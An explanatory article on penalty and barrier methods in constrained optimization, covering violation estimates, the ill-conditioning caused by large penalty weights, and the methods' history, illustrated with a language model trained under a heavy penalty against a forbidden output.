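# Penalty methods in constrained optimization and the ill-conditioning of very large penalties

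## What is a penalty method?

A penalty method is a way to solve a constrained optimization problem, in which the solution must minimize a function while meeting certain conditions. The method replaces the conditions with a term, added to the function, that grows the further a point is from meeting them. The idea dates from the 1940s, and engineers use it today to stop simulated solid bodies from passing through one another.

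Penalty methods also appear in machine learning. Suppose a developer wants a language model never to produce some output, such as a customer's password. The developer adds a term to the training loss that measures how probable the output is, and multiplies that term by a million. Whether this amounts to a rule depends on where the combined loss is lowest and whether training can reach that point.

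### Constraints and violations

The objective f(x) is the function to be minimized, where x is a list of numbers. In training, x is the network's parameters and f is the task loss. A constraint is a condition on x, either an equality c(x) = 0 or an inequality g(x) ≤ ε. For the developer, g(x) would be the probability of the forbidden output and ε the highest probability they will accept.

Gould (2000) uses the British high-pressure gas network as an example in *An introduction to algorithms for continuous optimization*. The unknowns are the pressures at the junctions and the flows in the pipes, about 400 numbers, and the objective might be the fuel the compressors burn. At every junction, the gas flowing in must equal the gas flowing out plus what customers draw off, which gives one equality constraint per junction. Safety limits on pressure give inequality constraints.

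A point is feasible if it meets every constraint. The violation of a constraint is the amount by which a point misses it. If gas flows of 5 and 3 enter a junction, 6 leaves and customers take 1, then 1 unit is unaccounted for, which is the violation. For an inequality g(x) ≤ ε, the violation is max(0, g(x) − ε). If the pressure limit is 85 atmospheres, the violation is 5 at a pressure of 90 and 0 at a pressure of 80.

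### The multiplier as a price

A smaller problem shows how a constraint limits how low the objective can go. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* minimizes x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁² + x₂² − 2 = 0. The feasible points form a circle, and the objective's lowest value on it is −2, at (−1, −1).

The gradient of a function, written ∇f, is the vector of its first derivatives, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Here ∇f is (1, 1) everywhere. The gradient of the constraint function is (2x₁, 2x₂), which at the solution equals (−2, −2). The two gradients lie along the same line, and at a solution they have to. If ∇f had any component along the circle, a short move along the circle would lower the objective without breaking the constraint, and the point would not be the best one. So some number λ satisfies

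∇f + λ∇c = 0.

This number is the Lagrange multiplier. The equation sets the gradient of the function f + λc, called the Lagrangian, to zero. In the example, (1, 1) + λ(−2, −2) = 0, so the multiplier at the solution, λ*, is 0.5.

The multiplier λ* is the rate at which the best objective value improves as the constraint is relaxed. If x₁² + x₂² is allowed to equal 2.1 instead of 2, the best objective value falls from −2 to about −2.049, an improvement of 0.049 for a relaxation of 0.1, or roughly 0.5 per unit. For an inequality, the multiplier is never negative, and it is zero when the constraint has slack, because relaxing a pressure limit that the best plan does not reach improves nothing. In the developer's problem, λ* is how much the task loss could fall per unit of extra probability allowed to the forbidden output. It is low if the output is of no use for the task and high if avoiding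 the output also damages answers the developer wants.

### Curvature and the condition number

Whether an algorithm can find a minimizer in reasonable time depends on the function's second derivatives. The Hessian is the matrix of these derivatives, and it describes how the function curves in every direction. For example, the graph of ½(x₁² + 100x₂²) is a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at the origin. The function's gradient is (x₁, 100x₂), and its Hessian is diagonal, with entries 1 and 100, which are also its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the curvature in a particular direction, here 1 along the valley floor and 100 up its walls.

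The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, in this case 100. When κ is large, gradient descent, which repeatedly moves against the gradient by a fixed multiple of it, is slow. If the multiple exceeds 0.02, each step overshoots across the valley and lands higher up the opposite wall. With a safe multiple of 0.01, the distance to the minimum along the valley floor shrinks by only 1 per cent per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 230 steps. If both curvatures were 1, a single step with a multiple of 1 would reach the bottom. A problem with a very large condition number is called ill-conditioned. A heavy penalty tends to make a problem ill-conditioned because it steepens the walls without changing the floor.

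### Penalties and barriers

The quadratic penalty method minimizes f(x) + (μ/2)c(x)² instead of solving the constrained problem directly, where the penalty weight μ sets how heavily a violation counts. In the circle problem, the minimizer is near (−1.1, −1.1), a little outside the circle, when μ = 1, and near (−1.01, −1.01) when μ = 10. The remaining violation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/μ but generally never reaches zero.

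A penalty is exact if minimizing the penalized objective solves the original problem at some finite weight. The usual choice is μ times the unsquared violation, which turns the circle problem into minimizing x₁ + x₂ + μ|x₁² + x₂² − 2|. The weight must exceed the Lagrange multiplier λ*, which is 0.5 here. For every such μ, the minimizer is exactly (−1, −1), so increasing the weight further does not change the answer. For an inequality, the corresponding choice is the hinge penalty, μ max(0, g(x) − ε). The drawback of the hinge penalty is a sharp corner at the edge of the feasible region, where the gradient does not exist.

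The augmented Lagrangian, f(x) + λc(x) + (μ/2)c(x)², combines a quadratic penalty with an estimate λ of the multiplier. After each minimization, the algorithm improves the estimate by adding μc(x), then minimizes again. On the circle problem, with μ = 1 and λ = 0.4, close to the true multiplier of 0.5, the minimizer is near (−1.02, −1.02). This is much closer to the solution than the (−1.1, −1.1) that the quadratic penalty gives with the same μ.

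A barrier method instead keeps its iterates, the successive points the algorithm visits, inside the feasible region. It applies to inequality constraints and adds a term that rises to infinity as a point approaches the boundary from within. The *Tribute to Margaret Wright*, a note on a mathematician who worked on these methods, describes the common logarithmic form, which for a constraint g(x) ≤ ε is −r log(ε − g(x)) with a small positive r. For example, to minimize x subject to x ≥ 1, one minimizes x − r log(x − 1), which gives x = 1 + r. This point is always feasible, lies slightly inside the boundary, and approaches the true solution as r falls to zero.

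A barrier behaves more like a prohibition during the search than any penalty does, but it needs a starting point strictly inside the feasible region. A language model that already produces the forbidden output too often is outside that region, where the logarithm is undefined, so the developer would first have to find acceptable parameters some other way. A barrier also can't be used for an equality constraint such as the circle, because the feasible region has no interior.

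### From Courant to sequential minimization

Richard Courant described the penalty idea in a May 1941 address to the American Mathematical Society, published in 1943 as *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*. He considered a stretched membrane under pressure. Clamping the rim constrains the deflection there to be zero. Courant instead left the rim free and added to the membrane's energy a term γ times the squared deflection, summed around the rim. At equilibrium, the deflection at each point of the rim then equals the slope there divided by γ, so it vanishes only as γ grows without limit. He concluded that a rigid constraint, such as a perfect clamp, is an idealization, the limit of very large restoring forces.

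Gustafsson and Stenberg (2025), in *Finite element methods for elastic contact*, regard this lecture as the starting point of penalty methods in optimization. Many readers know Courant's paper instead for its triangular finite elements, but Gustafsson and Stenberg note that he added those in an appendix to the printed version. They interpret the penalty in the same mechanical way, as a layer of springs between surfaces that should coincide where two bodies meet.

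In the 1960s, Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick built a general method from such ideas and called it the sequential unconstrained minimization technique (SUMT). Their first paper on it, *The Sequential Unconstrained Minimization Technique for Nonlinear Programing, a Primal-Dual Method*, took up C. W. Carroll's proposal to replace one constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones. It supplied the theory for convex problems, in which every local minimizer is also a global one. This version of SUMT is a barrier method, so the points it generates are feasible. *Extensions of SUMT for Nonlinear Programming* added equality constraints.

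Fiacco (1967), in *Mathematical Programming by Generalized Sequential Unconstrained Methods*, put interior functions, or barriers, whose parameter falls to zero, into one framework with exterior functions, or penalties in the modern sense, whose weight rises to infinity. The common summary of the technique as "solve a series of problems with rising weights" therefore describes only the exterior methods. Nash (1998), in *SUMT (Revisited)*, calls Fiacco and McCormick's 1968 book a classic. Wright (2005), in *The interior-point revolution in optimization*, recounts that barrier methods were widely used in the 1960s but lost almost all their following in the 1970s to newer techniques, including the augmented Lagrangian.

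An exterior penalty method starts with a moderate weight and minimizes the penalized function approximately. If the result still violates the constraints too much, the method raises the weight and minimizes again, starting from the point just found. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* suggests multiplying the weight by 10 when the last minimization took little computation and by only 1.5 when it took a lot. Because each minimizer lies close to the next, a few steps may be enough at each stage.

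The first weight cannot be too small. The same chapter gives the example of minimizing −5x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ = 1, whose solution is (1, 0). With a quadratic penalty of weight below 10, the penalized function has no minimizer. As x₁ grows, the objective falls faster than the penalty rises, so the penalized function decreases without limit.

### Why the idea attracted people

With the constraints gone, any algorithm for unconstrained minimization will work, and good ones already existed. The quadratic penalty is especially convenient because, with equality constraints, the penalized function is as smooth as the objective and constraint functions.

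Courant had a similar motive before there was any software to reuse. He approximated the shape of a membrane by a sum of simple functions with adjustable coefficients. If the rim was clamped, each function had to vanish along the whole rim, which ruled out most of the simple choices, including the ordinary polynomials that would do for a free rim. The penalty let him treat the clamped problem as a free one, but he noted that a larger γ requires more terms in the sum for reasonable accuracy. He therefore advised making γ large enough to imitate a clamp but "small enough to keep the necessary labor within reasonable bounds".

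The developer of the language model has the same convenience. The standard training algorithms for neural networks are unconstrained minimizers that follow the gradient of whatever loss they receive, so adding a penalty takes one extra line of code and no other change to the training program. This approach uses the penalty function of Courant and Fiacco without the sequence of increasing weights. Setting the weight to a million from the first step skips the easier problems, whose solutions would have provided a good starting point for the hard one.

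## How close does a quadratic penalty come to meeting the constraint?

Suppose that training did reach the lowest point of a loss with a penalty weight of a million. Some violation would remain even there, and a problem with two variables shows exactly how much:

minimize ½(u − 2)² + ½(v − 1)² subject to u = 0.

Without the constraint, the minimizer is (2, 1), where the objective is 0. The constraint function is c(u, v) = u, so the violation is |u|. Requiring u = 0 moves the solution to (0, 1), where the objective is 2. At this point, ∇f is (−2, 0) and ∇c is (1, 0), so ∇f + λ∇c = 0 gives a multiplier of λ* = 2.

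The quadratic penalty method instead minimizes ½(u − 2)² + ½(v − 1)² + (μ/2)u². At the minimizer, both derivatives are zero:

(u − 2) + μu = 0 and v − 1 = 0.

Hence u = 2/(1 + μ) and v = 1. Three weights give these results:

| Penalty weight μ | Violation u | Objective f | μ × violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2 | 1.62 | 1.8 |
| 999 | 0.002 | 1.996 | 1.998 |
| 999,999 | 0.000002 | 1.999996 | 1.999998 |

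The objective is below 2 in every row, which is possible only because every row breaks the constraint a little.

### Why some violation always remains

Increasing u by a small amount δ from the solution (0, 1) lowers the objective by 2δ − δ²/2 and raises the penalty by μδ²/2. The total therefore falls whenever δ is less than 4/(1 + μ), which is 0.000004 at the largest weight in the table. A larger μ narrows this range but never eliminates it, because at u = 0 the squared violation has zero slope and the objective has a slope of −2. The exception is a problem with λ* = 0, where the constraint does not raise the minimum of the objective and the minimizer can meet the constraint exactly.

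The spring picture, which goes back to Courant, gives the same result. The objective pulls u towards 2 with a force of 2 − u, and a spring of stiffness μ pulls it back towards 0 with a force of μu. A stiffer spring stretches less before the forces balance, but u never reaches 0 because the spring exerts no force there to balance the objective's pull.

### The violation is roughly λ*/μ

The same balance holds in general. Write x_μ for the minimizer of f(x) + (μ/2)c(x)². The gradient of this function is zero at x_μ, so

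∇f(x_μ) + μc(x_μ)∇c(x_μ) = 0.

At the solution of the constrained problem, ∇f + λ*∇c = 0. The two equations have the same form, with μc(x_μ) in the place of λ*. If x_μ approaches the solution as μ grows, and ∇c is not zero there, then μc(x_μ) must approach λ*. For large weights, therefore,

c(x_μ) ≈ λ*/μ.

The product in the last column of the table approaches 2. In the circle problem, where λ* = 0.5, the rule predicts a violation of 0.5 at μ = 1 and 0.05 at μ = 10, and the true values are about 0.45 and 0.049.

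The sign of λ* determines which side of the constraint the penalized minimizer lies on. A lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming* uses the example of minimizing ½(x₁² + x₂²) subject to x₁ = 1, for which λ* = −1. The penalized minimizer has x₁ = μ/(μ + 1), which is always less than 1.

For an inequality g(x) ≤ ε, the quadratic penalty is (μ/2) max(0, g(x) − ε)², and the rule gives the amount by which g exceeds ε. Hauser (2005), in *The Penalty Function Method*, proves convergence for both inequalities and equalities and concludes that in practice the weight has to match the desired precision. Suppose the developer from the previous section allows the forbidden output a probability of one in a million, and λ* is 2. A weight of a million then leaves a probability of about three in a million, three times the limit. If λ* were 1,000, the same weight would leave a probability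 of about one in a thousand.

The units matter too. If the developer measures probability in per cent instead of as a fraction, each violation is 100 times as large, and the same μ imposes a penalty 10,000 times as large because the violation is squared. How closely a weight of a million enforces the constraint therefore depends on the scale of the constraint function, as well as on the size of λ*.

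A developer rarely knows the multiplier λ* in advance, but can estimate it by running the method with a moderate weight μ and multiplying μ by the resulting violation. In the two-variable problem, μ = 9 gives an estimate of 1.8. Dividing this by a target violation of 0.002 gives a weight of 900, close to the 999 required. Izmailov and Solodov (2022), in *Convergence Rate Estimates for Penalty Methods Revisited*, remark that specialists now rarely solve a problem directly with a smooth penalty of this kind, but that one or a few such minimizations can still supply good multiplier estimates for other algorithms.

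Izmailov and Solodov also use a lemma from earlier work that identifies the problem the penalized minimizer solves. Suppose x_μ is a global minimizer with a violation of 0.2. Any other point with a violation of 0.2 or less has no larger a penalty. If its objective were also lower, its total would be lower, and x_μ would not be the minimizer. So x_μ has the lowest objective of all points that violate the constraint by at most 0.2. Choosing a weight therefore sets a tolerance, but the developer learns what it is only after the minimization.

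### When the rule fails

The derivation assumed that ∇c is nonzero at the solution. With several constraints, the corresponding assumption is that their gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Izmailov and Solodov assume somewhat weaker conditions of this type, along with a condition on second derivatives, and prove that the distance from x_μ to the solution and the error in the multiplier estimate both shrink at least as fast as 1/μ.

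Whether the condition holds can depend on how the constraint is written. The equation u² = 0 has the same solution as u = 0, but its gradient, 2u, is zero there, and no multiplier satisfies ∇f + λ∇c = 0. The penalty becomes (μ/2)u⁴, and setting the derivative to zero gives u ≈ 1/μ^(1/3). When μ is a million, u is about 0.01, which is 5,000 times the 0.000002 obtained with u = 0, because a fourth power is flatter near zero than a square and so allows more violation. This agrees with a general result of Izmailov and Solodov that when the penalty raises the violation to a power q greater than 1, the error is of order 1/μ^(1/(q−1)).

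### Convergence for global minimizers

The rule λ*/μ applies only if x_μ approaches the solution. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* contains a theorem that guarantees this under a strong assumption. If each point in a sequence is an exact global minimizer of the penalized objective, and the weights increase without limit, then every limit point of the sequence (a point to which some subsequence converges) is a global solution of the constrained problem.

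The proof compares x_μ with a global solution x̄. Because x̄ is feasible, it pays no penalty, so its total is f(x̄) at every weight. The total at x_μ cannot be higher:

f(x_μ) + (μ/2)c(x_μ)² ≤ f(x̄).

Rearranging gives c(x_μ)² ≤ (2/μ)(f(x̄) − f(x_μ)). Along iterates that approach a limit point, the difference in brackets stays bounded while 2/μ goes to zero, so the limit point is feasible. The first inequality also implies f(x_μ) ≤ f(x̄), so the objective at the limit point is no higher than the best feasible value, and the limit point is a solution. In the two-variable problem at μ = 9, the bound allows a violation of up to 0.29, and the actual violation is 0.2.

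Goyens and Grapiglia (2026), in *Complexity of quadratic penalty methods with adaptive accuracy under a PL condition*, consider this theorem "of little practical value". Very large weights make the penalized problem ill-conditioned, and in general no algorithm is guaranteed to find a global minimizer. A local version of the theorem also holds. Izmailov and Solodov note that once the weight is large enough, the penalized objective has a local minimizer near every strict local solution of the constrained problem, meaning a feasible point with a lower objective value than all other feasible points around it. An algorithm may still end up at a different local minimizer.

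### Weights too small for a minimum to exist

In the earlier example of minimizing −5x² + y² subject to x = 1, the penalized objective has no minimizer when μ < 10, because the coefficient of x², μ/2 − 5, is negative. At μ = 10 the x² terms cancel and leave −10x + 5 + y², which also has no minimum.

When μ is above 10, the minimizer is x = μ/(μ − 10), y = 0. At μ = 11 this gives x = 11, a violation of 10. The multiplier is λ* = 10, so the rule λ*/μ gives a violation of only 0.91. At μ = 1,000 the violation is 0.0101, and the rule gives 0.01. The rule is accurate only when μ is well above the threshold, which varies from problem to problem. *Penalty methods*, a set of online course notes, uses the example of minimizing −x₁x₂ subject to x₁ + 2x₂ = 4, where any weight above 1/4 produces a minimum.

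For some objectives, no penalty weight can stop the penalized objective from falling without limit. For example, minimizing −u⁴ subject to u = 0 gives the penalized objective (μ/2)u² − u⁴, which has a local minimum at the solution but falls without limit once u is far enough from zero. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* notes that exact penalties and augmented Lagrangians have the same weakness, and recommends that software raise the weight, and if necessary restore the starting point, when the iterates seem to diverge. This problem cannot occur with the usual training loss of a language model, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next word, because neither the loss nor the penalty can be negative.

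### Infeasible stationary points

In practice, an algorithm stops when the gradient of the penalized objective is close to zero. A point where a function's gradient is exactly zero is a stationary point, and it need not be a minimizer. A second theorem in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* covers this more realistic case. It assumes that the weights rise without limit and that the gradient at the stopping points shrinks to zero. Any limit point then falls under one of two descriptions:

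- If it is infeasible, it is a stationary point of the squared violation.
- If it is feasible and the constraint gradients are linearly independent there, it satisfies ∇f + λ∇c = 0 for some λ, and μ times the constraint function converges to that λ.

For a single constraint, the proof starts from the stopping rule, which requires ‖∇f + μc∇c‖ ≤ τ for some small τ. Therefore ‖c∇c‖ ≤ (τ + ‖∇f‖)/μ. This bound goes to zero as μ grows, so c∇c = 0 at the limit point. If the point is infeasible, then ∇c = 0 and the point is stationary for the squared violation c², whose gradient is 2c∇c. If the point is feasible and ∇c is nonzero, solving the stopping equation for μc shows that μc converges to the multiplier.

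A small change to the running example produces an infeasible limit. The objective is still ½(u − 2)², but v is dropped and the constraint becomes u³ − 3u + 3 = 0, which only u ≈ −2.10 satisfies. Gradient descent with small steps, starting at the objective's minimum, u = 2, moves left as the constraint function falls from 5 to 1. It stops near u = 1, because further left the constraint function rises again, reaching 5 at u = −1 before it falls to zero. The violation there is about 1 for every large penalty weight μ. Increasing μ does not help the algorithm escape, because the penalized objective rises by about 12μ between u = 1 and u = −1.

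If a problem has no feasible point, the method can do no better than this, and the textbook chapter reports that it often converges to a minimizer of the squared violation. The example shows that this can also happen when a feasible point exists. Cartis, in *Penalty methods for constrained optimization problems*, warns that the method can converge to such points when the constraint gradients are linearly dependent. *Complexity Analysis of Convex Majorization Schemes for Nonconvex Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes the same difficulty for augmented Lagrangian methods that solve each subproblem only to a stationary point. The common remedy is to assume that the squared violation has a substantial gradient wherever the violation is substantial, which rules out such points.

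### How large a weight guarantees a given violation

Goyens and Grapiglia use an assumption of this type, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For one constraint, it requires the length of c∇c to be at least a fixed positive multiple of |c|. They need this to hold only near the feasible set. The constraint x(1 − x) = 0, which restricts x to 0 or 1, satisfies the condition for violations up to any fixed level below 1/4. At x = ½ the violation is 1/4 and the gradient is zero, so the condition fails.

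Their bounds apply to an algorithm that starts from a nearly feasible point x₀ and never ends a minimization with a higher penalized objective than at x₀. Without the PL condition, a weight of 4(f(x₀) − f_low)/ε², where f_low is a lower bound on the objective, guarantees a violation of at most ε. At any point with a larger violation, the increase in the penalty from x₀ would exceed the largest possible decrease in the objective. With the PL condition and an objective that is low only within a bounded region, a weight of order 1/ε is enough.

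In the two-variable problem, with a starting point of (0, 1) and a target violation of 0.002, the general bound on the penalty weight is 2,000,000 and the PL bound is about 1,400. The weight actually required is 999. The constraint u² = 0 fails the PL condition and needs a weight of about 1/ε^1.5, a rate between those of the two bounds.

Starting nearly feasible also keeps the algorithm out of the trap at u = 1. Near u = −2.10, the starting total hardly depends on the weight. The total at u = 1 is at least μ/2, so the algorithm cannot finish there when the weight is large. If the objective's gradient stays bounded, Goyens and Grapiglia can let the algorithm start anywhere in the region where the PL condition holds. A language model that already often produces the forbidden output may start outside that region, in which case the bounds do not apply at any weight.

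## Why do large penalties make a problem ill-conditioned?

In the two-variable problem, a penalty weight of 999,999 puts the minimizer at u = 0.000002 and v = 1, which is close enough to the constraint for most purposes. But gradient descent needs about 100,000 times as many steps to get near this point as it does to get near the minimizer for a weight of 9.

The cause is the curvature of the penalized objective, ½(u − 2)² + ½(v − 1)² + (μ/2)u². Its second derivative is 1 + μ in the u direction and 1 in the v direction, so the condition number is

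κ = 1 + μ.

### Gradient descent on the two-variable problem

Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a fixed number s, the step size. The derivative in the v direction is v − 1, so each step multiplies the error v − 1 by 1 − s. In the u direction, each step multiplies the error by 1 − s(1 + μ), so the error shrinks only if s is less than 2/(1 + μ). A step size of 0.1 works well at μ = 9, but at μ = 999 each step multiplies the error in u by −99.

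A step size of 1/(1 + μ) is safe and moves u to its minimizing value in one step, but it moves v only a fraction 1/κ of the remaining distance.

| Penalty weight μ | Condition number κ | Step size must be below | Steps to cut the error in v by a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0.2 | 66 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 6,900 |
| 999,999 | 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 6.9 million |

With a large penalty weight, gradient descent meets the constraint quickly but reduces the objective slowly. Suppose it starts at (2, 0) with the largest weight in the table. The first step takes u from 2 to 0.000002, so the constraint is nearly met. The objective is then 2.5, while the best feasible value is 2. After another thousand steps, the objective is still 2.499. Someone who watched only the constraint violation would think the minimization had finished after one step.

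For large μ, nearly doubling the step size to 2/(2 + μ) roughly halves the step counts, and this is the best fixed step size for reducing the slower of the two errors. But u now overshoots its minimizing value at every step, and its error shrinks as slowly as the error in v, so progress is faster on the objective but slower on the constraint.

Conjugate gradient and quasi-Newton methods use the gradients from earlier steps to choose better directions, but *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* warns that many of them also perform poorly on a Hessian this ill-conditioned.

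### The Hessian near the solution

The same split into steep and shallow directions appears in almost any problem with a heavy quadratic penalty. Take n variables and m equality constraints c₁, …, c_m. The gradient of the penalized objective is ∇f + μ∑cᵢ∇cᵢ. Differentiating again with the product rule gives the Hessian

∇²f + ∑(μcᵢ)∇²cᵢ + μAᵀA,

where A is the matrix whose rows are the constraint gradients. At the penalized minimizer, each product μcᵢ is close to the multiplier λᵢ*, as the previous section showed. The first two terms are therefore close to the Hessian of the Lagrangian, which does not depend on μ:

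penalized Hessian ≈ Hessian of the Lagrangian + μAᵀA.

Along a direction p of unit length, the last term contributes a curvature of μ‖Ap‖². The entries of Ap are the rates at which the constraint functions change along p. If p is tangent to every constraint, then Ap = 0 and the term adds no curvature, however large μ is. When the constraint gradients are linearly independent, the tangent directions form a space of dimension n − m, and the term adds curvature proportional to μ in the m dimensions perpendicular to that space.

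In *Penalty and augmented Lagrangian methods for equality constrained optimization*, Gould shows that as the penalty weight μ grows, m of the Hessian's eigenvalues, one for each constraint, grow in proportion to it. The other n − m approach the curvatures of the Lagrangian along the tangent directions, so the condition number also grows in proportion to μ. For a network with a billion parameters and a single constraint, only one eigenvalue grows with μ.

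In the circle problem, which minimizes x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁² + x₂² − 2 = 0, the objective has no curvature. The Hessian of the constraint function is twice the identity matrix, and λ* = 0.5, so the Hessian of the Lagrangian is the identity. The constraint gradient at the solution is (−2, −2), with a squared length of 8. The eigenvalues of the penalized objective's Hessian are therefore about 1 along the circle and 1 + 8μ across it. At μ = 10, the exact values at the penalized minimizer are 0.99 and 83.

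The objective can curve upwards along the constraint even when it curves downwards in other directions. The online course notes *Penalty methods* work out the Hessian for minimizing −x₁x₂ subject to x₁ + 2x₂ = 4, and find a condition number of about 25μ/4. This is the ratio of the curvatures across and along the constraint. The curvature across it is about 5μ, because the constraint gradient (1, 2) has a squared length of 5, and the curvature along it is 4/5.

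Small penalty weights need not harm the conditioning. In the earlier example of minimizing −5x² + y² subject to x = 1, the second derivatives of the penalized objective are μ − 10 and 2. At μ = 12 both are 2, so the condition number κ is 1, the best possible value. A heavier penalty worsens the conditioning only above μ = 12, and κ reaches 500 at μ = 1,010.

### Accuracy and conditioning

Larger weights reduce the violation but worsen the conditioning. In the two-variable problem, the violation is 2/(1 + μ) and the condition number is 1 + μ, so their product is always 2. Cutting the violation to a tenth makes the condition number ten times as large, and gradient descent then needs about ten times as many steps.

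Changing the constraint's units does not improve this trade-off. Switching from fractions to per cent, as in the previous section, makes AᵀA 10,000 times as large, but the weight needed for the same accuracy is 10,000 times smaller. The product μAᵀA and the condition number therefore stay the same. As a result, a weight of 100 in one developer's code can cause the same ill-conditioning as a weight of a million in another's.

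### Lootsma, Murray and the reaction

F. A. Lootsma (1969) and Walter Murray, in *Analytical expressions for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian matrices* (1971), showed that these Hessians become ill-conditioned. Forsgren, Gill and Wright, in *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization* (2002), describe the result for barrier functions, whose Hessians become singular in the limit, and report that Lootsma and Murray reached it independently in the late 1960s. Gould, in *On the Convergence of a Sequential Penalty Function Method for Constrained Minimization* (1989), restates Murray's result for quadratic penalties. The largest eigenvalue of the penalized Hessian, divided by μ, tends to the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, while the smallest tends to the smallest curvature of the Lagrangian along the tangent directions.

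The finding contributed to the decline of barrier methods in the 1970s. According to Forsgren and colleagues, researchers began to doubt that barrier methods were reliable just as rival techniques without this defect appeared. Gould (1986), in *On the Accurate Determination of Search Directions for Simple Differentiable Penalty Functions*, recalls that people thought the ill-conditioning was catastrophic, and that simple quadratic penalties fell out of favour in the same decade. Some of the concern was about rounding errors in Newton's method, and the next section explains why that concern was exaggerated. The slow progress of gradient descent is a separate problem that does not involve rounding.

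*Constrained Gradient-Based Optimization*, a textbook chapter on engineering design, describes penalty methods as no longer used in its field, where more effective methods have replaced them. The chapter still covers them, partly because engineers often use penalties with gradient-free optimizers.

### The curved trough

The two-variable problem has an unusually simple constraint, a straight line, so the penalized objective is an exact quadratic and its Hessian is the same everywhere. If the constraint is curved, the steep direction changes from place to place, and the valley bends.

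*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* plots the penalized objective for the circle problem at μ = 10 and finds a trough of low values along the circle. Near the minimizer, the contours are banana-shaped. A quadratic function has elliptical contours, so a quadratic model that matches the penalized objective's value, gradient and Hessian at the current point is accurate only close to that point.

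How close depends on μ. Suppose the current point is the penalized minimizer, near (−1, −1), and consider moving a distance t in a straight line along the tangent to the circle. The objective x₁ + x₂ does not change along this line. The constraint function x₁² + x₂² − 2 rises by t², because the line leaves the circle behind as it bends away. The penalized objective then rises by approximately

½t² + (μ/2)t⁴.

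The quadratic model contains only the first term. The two terms are equal when t = 1/√μ, which is 0.32 at μ = 10 and 0.001 at μ = 1,000,000. At μ = 1,000,000, a move of 0.1 raises the penalized objective by about 50, whereas the quadratic model gives a rise of 0.005.

This matters most to an algorithm that still has some way to go along the trough. Suppose it is at (1, −1), a quarter of the way round the circle from the solution. The objective falls most steeply along the tangent there, by √2 per unit of distance, but a straight step of length t also adds a penalty of (μ/2)t⁴. The step lowers the total only if t is less than √2/μ^(1/3). When μ is a million, that limit is 0.014, while the solution is 2.2 away along the circle. Even an algorithm that always moved in the direction of the trough would need about 160 such steps, and more in practice, because the objective's slope along the circle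 declines towards the solution, which lowers the limit on t. Gradient descent, which also has to keep its step size below about 1/(4μ), moves less than a millionth of a unit at a time.

Newton's method moves to the lowest point of its quadratic model, so ill-conditioning by itself does not slow it down, although the curved trough can.

Far from the circle, the penalty dominates in every direction. At the centre, both curvatures of the penalized objective are −4μ, and the function has a local maximum nearby. From almost anywhere inside the circle, the direction of steepest descent points outwards towards the circle, so an algorithm first reaches the trough and then has to move slowly along it.

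A network's output probabilities are nonlinear functions of its parameters, so a limit on the probability of a forbidden output has a curved boundary. A heavy penalty for exceeding that limit will probably create a trough in the loss that is curved as well as steep.

### When large weights do no harm

Gould identifies two situations in which the ill-conditioning does not occur. In one, no constraint is active at the solution. If the constraint in the two-variable problem were u ≤ 3, the unconstrained minimizer (2, 1) would satisfy it strictly, so the penalty and its derivatives would be zero near that point and the condition number would be 1 at every weight.

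A large penalty on an equality constraint makes the problem ill-conditioned even when the unconstrained minimizer already satisfies the constraint, as it does for u = 2. The multiplier λ* is then zero and the penalized minimizer has no violation, but the penalty still adds μ to the curvature in the u direction. With μ = 999,999 and a step size of 1/(1 + μ), gradient descent still needs 6.9 million steps to reduce the error in v by a factor of 1,000.

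When an inequality does bind, the curvature differs on the two sides of the boundary. With the constraint u ≤ 0, the second derivative in the u direction is 1 where u is negative and 1 + μ where u is positive. The penalized minimizer lies slightly on the positive side, where the penalty applies, so the problem there is as ill-conditioned as with the equality. A step size that works on the feasible side can overshoot far on the infeasible side. With μ = 999, a step size of 1 moves an iterate from u = 2 to u = −1,996.

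The other situation arises when the gradients of the active constraints span the whole space, which requires at least as many active constraints as variables. If the two-variable problem also required v = 0, both curvatures would be 1 + μ, the condition number would be 1, and gradient descent could reach the minimizer in a single step. If the extra constraint were 10v = 0, the curvatures would be 1 + μ and 1 + 100μ, so the condition number would level off at about 100. Adding 2u = 0 instead would not help, because its gradient is parallel to that of u = 0 and so it adds no curvature in the v direction.

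This exception has little practical value. As *Constrained Gradient-Based Optimization* points out, two independent equality constraints on two variables leave no freedom to optimize. The penalties can then treat every direction alike only because the constraints leave no direction free. A developer who fine-tunes a model instead wants a few restrictions that leave the rest of the network free to learn the task.

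### Why the weight rises gradually

Increasing the penalty weight gradually affects how much work remains when the problem becomes ill-conditioned, but it doesn't change the condition number at the final weight.

In the two-variable problem, a run that starts again at (2, 0), but with μ = 9 and a step size of 0.1, brings the error in v below 0.001 after 66 steps. The weight then rises to 99, 999, and so on up to 999,999, with each minimization starting from the previous result (a warm start). At each new weight, v is already nearly right, and one step of size 1/(1 + μ) moves u to its new minimizing value. The whole sequence takes 71 steps, while starting at the final weight takes 6.9 million steps to reach the same accuracy in v.

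A single jump from 9 to 999,999 would also work in this simple problem, because the best value of v does not depend on μ. In most problems, a change in weight also shifts the minimizer along the trough by a distance of order 1/μ. The algorithm has to cover that distance with the short steps that the new weight allows, so small increases in weight help by keeping the distance short.

Gradual increases in the weight also limit the slope at the starting point. At the minimizer for weight μ, the gradients of the objective and the penalty cancel. Raising the weight to μ′ multiplies the penalty's gradient by μ′/μ, so the two no longer cancel. The remaining gradient is about (μ′/μ − 1) times as long as λ*∇c. In the two-variable problem, going from a weight of 9 to 99 leaves a gradient of length 18 at the old minimizer, while going straight to 999,999 leaves one of about 200,000.

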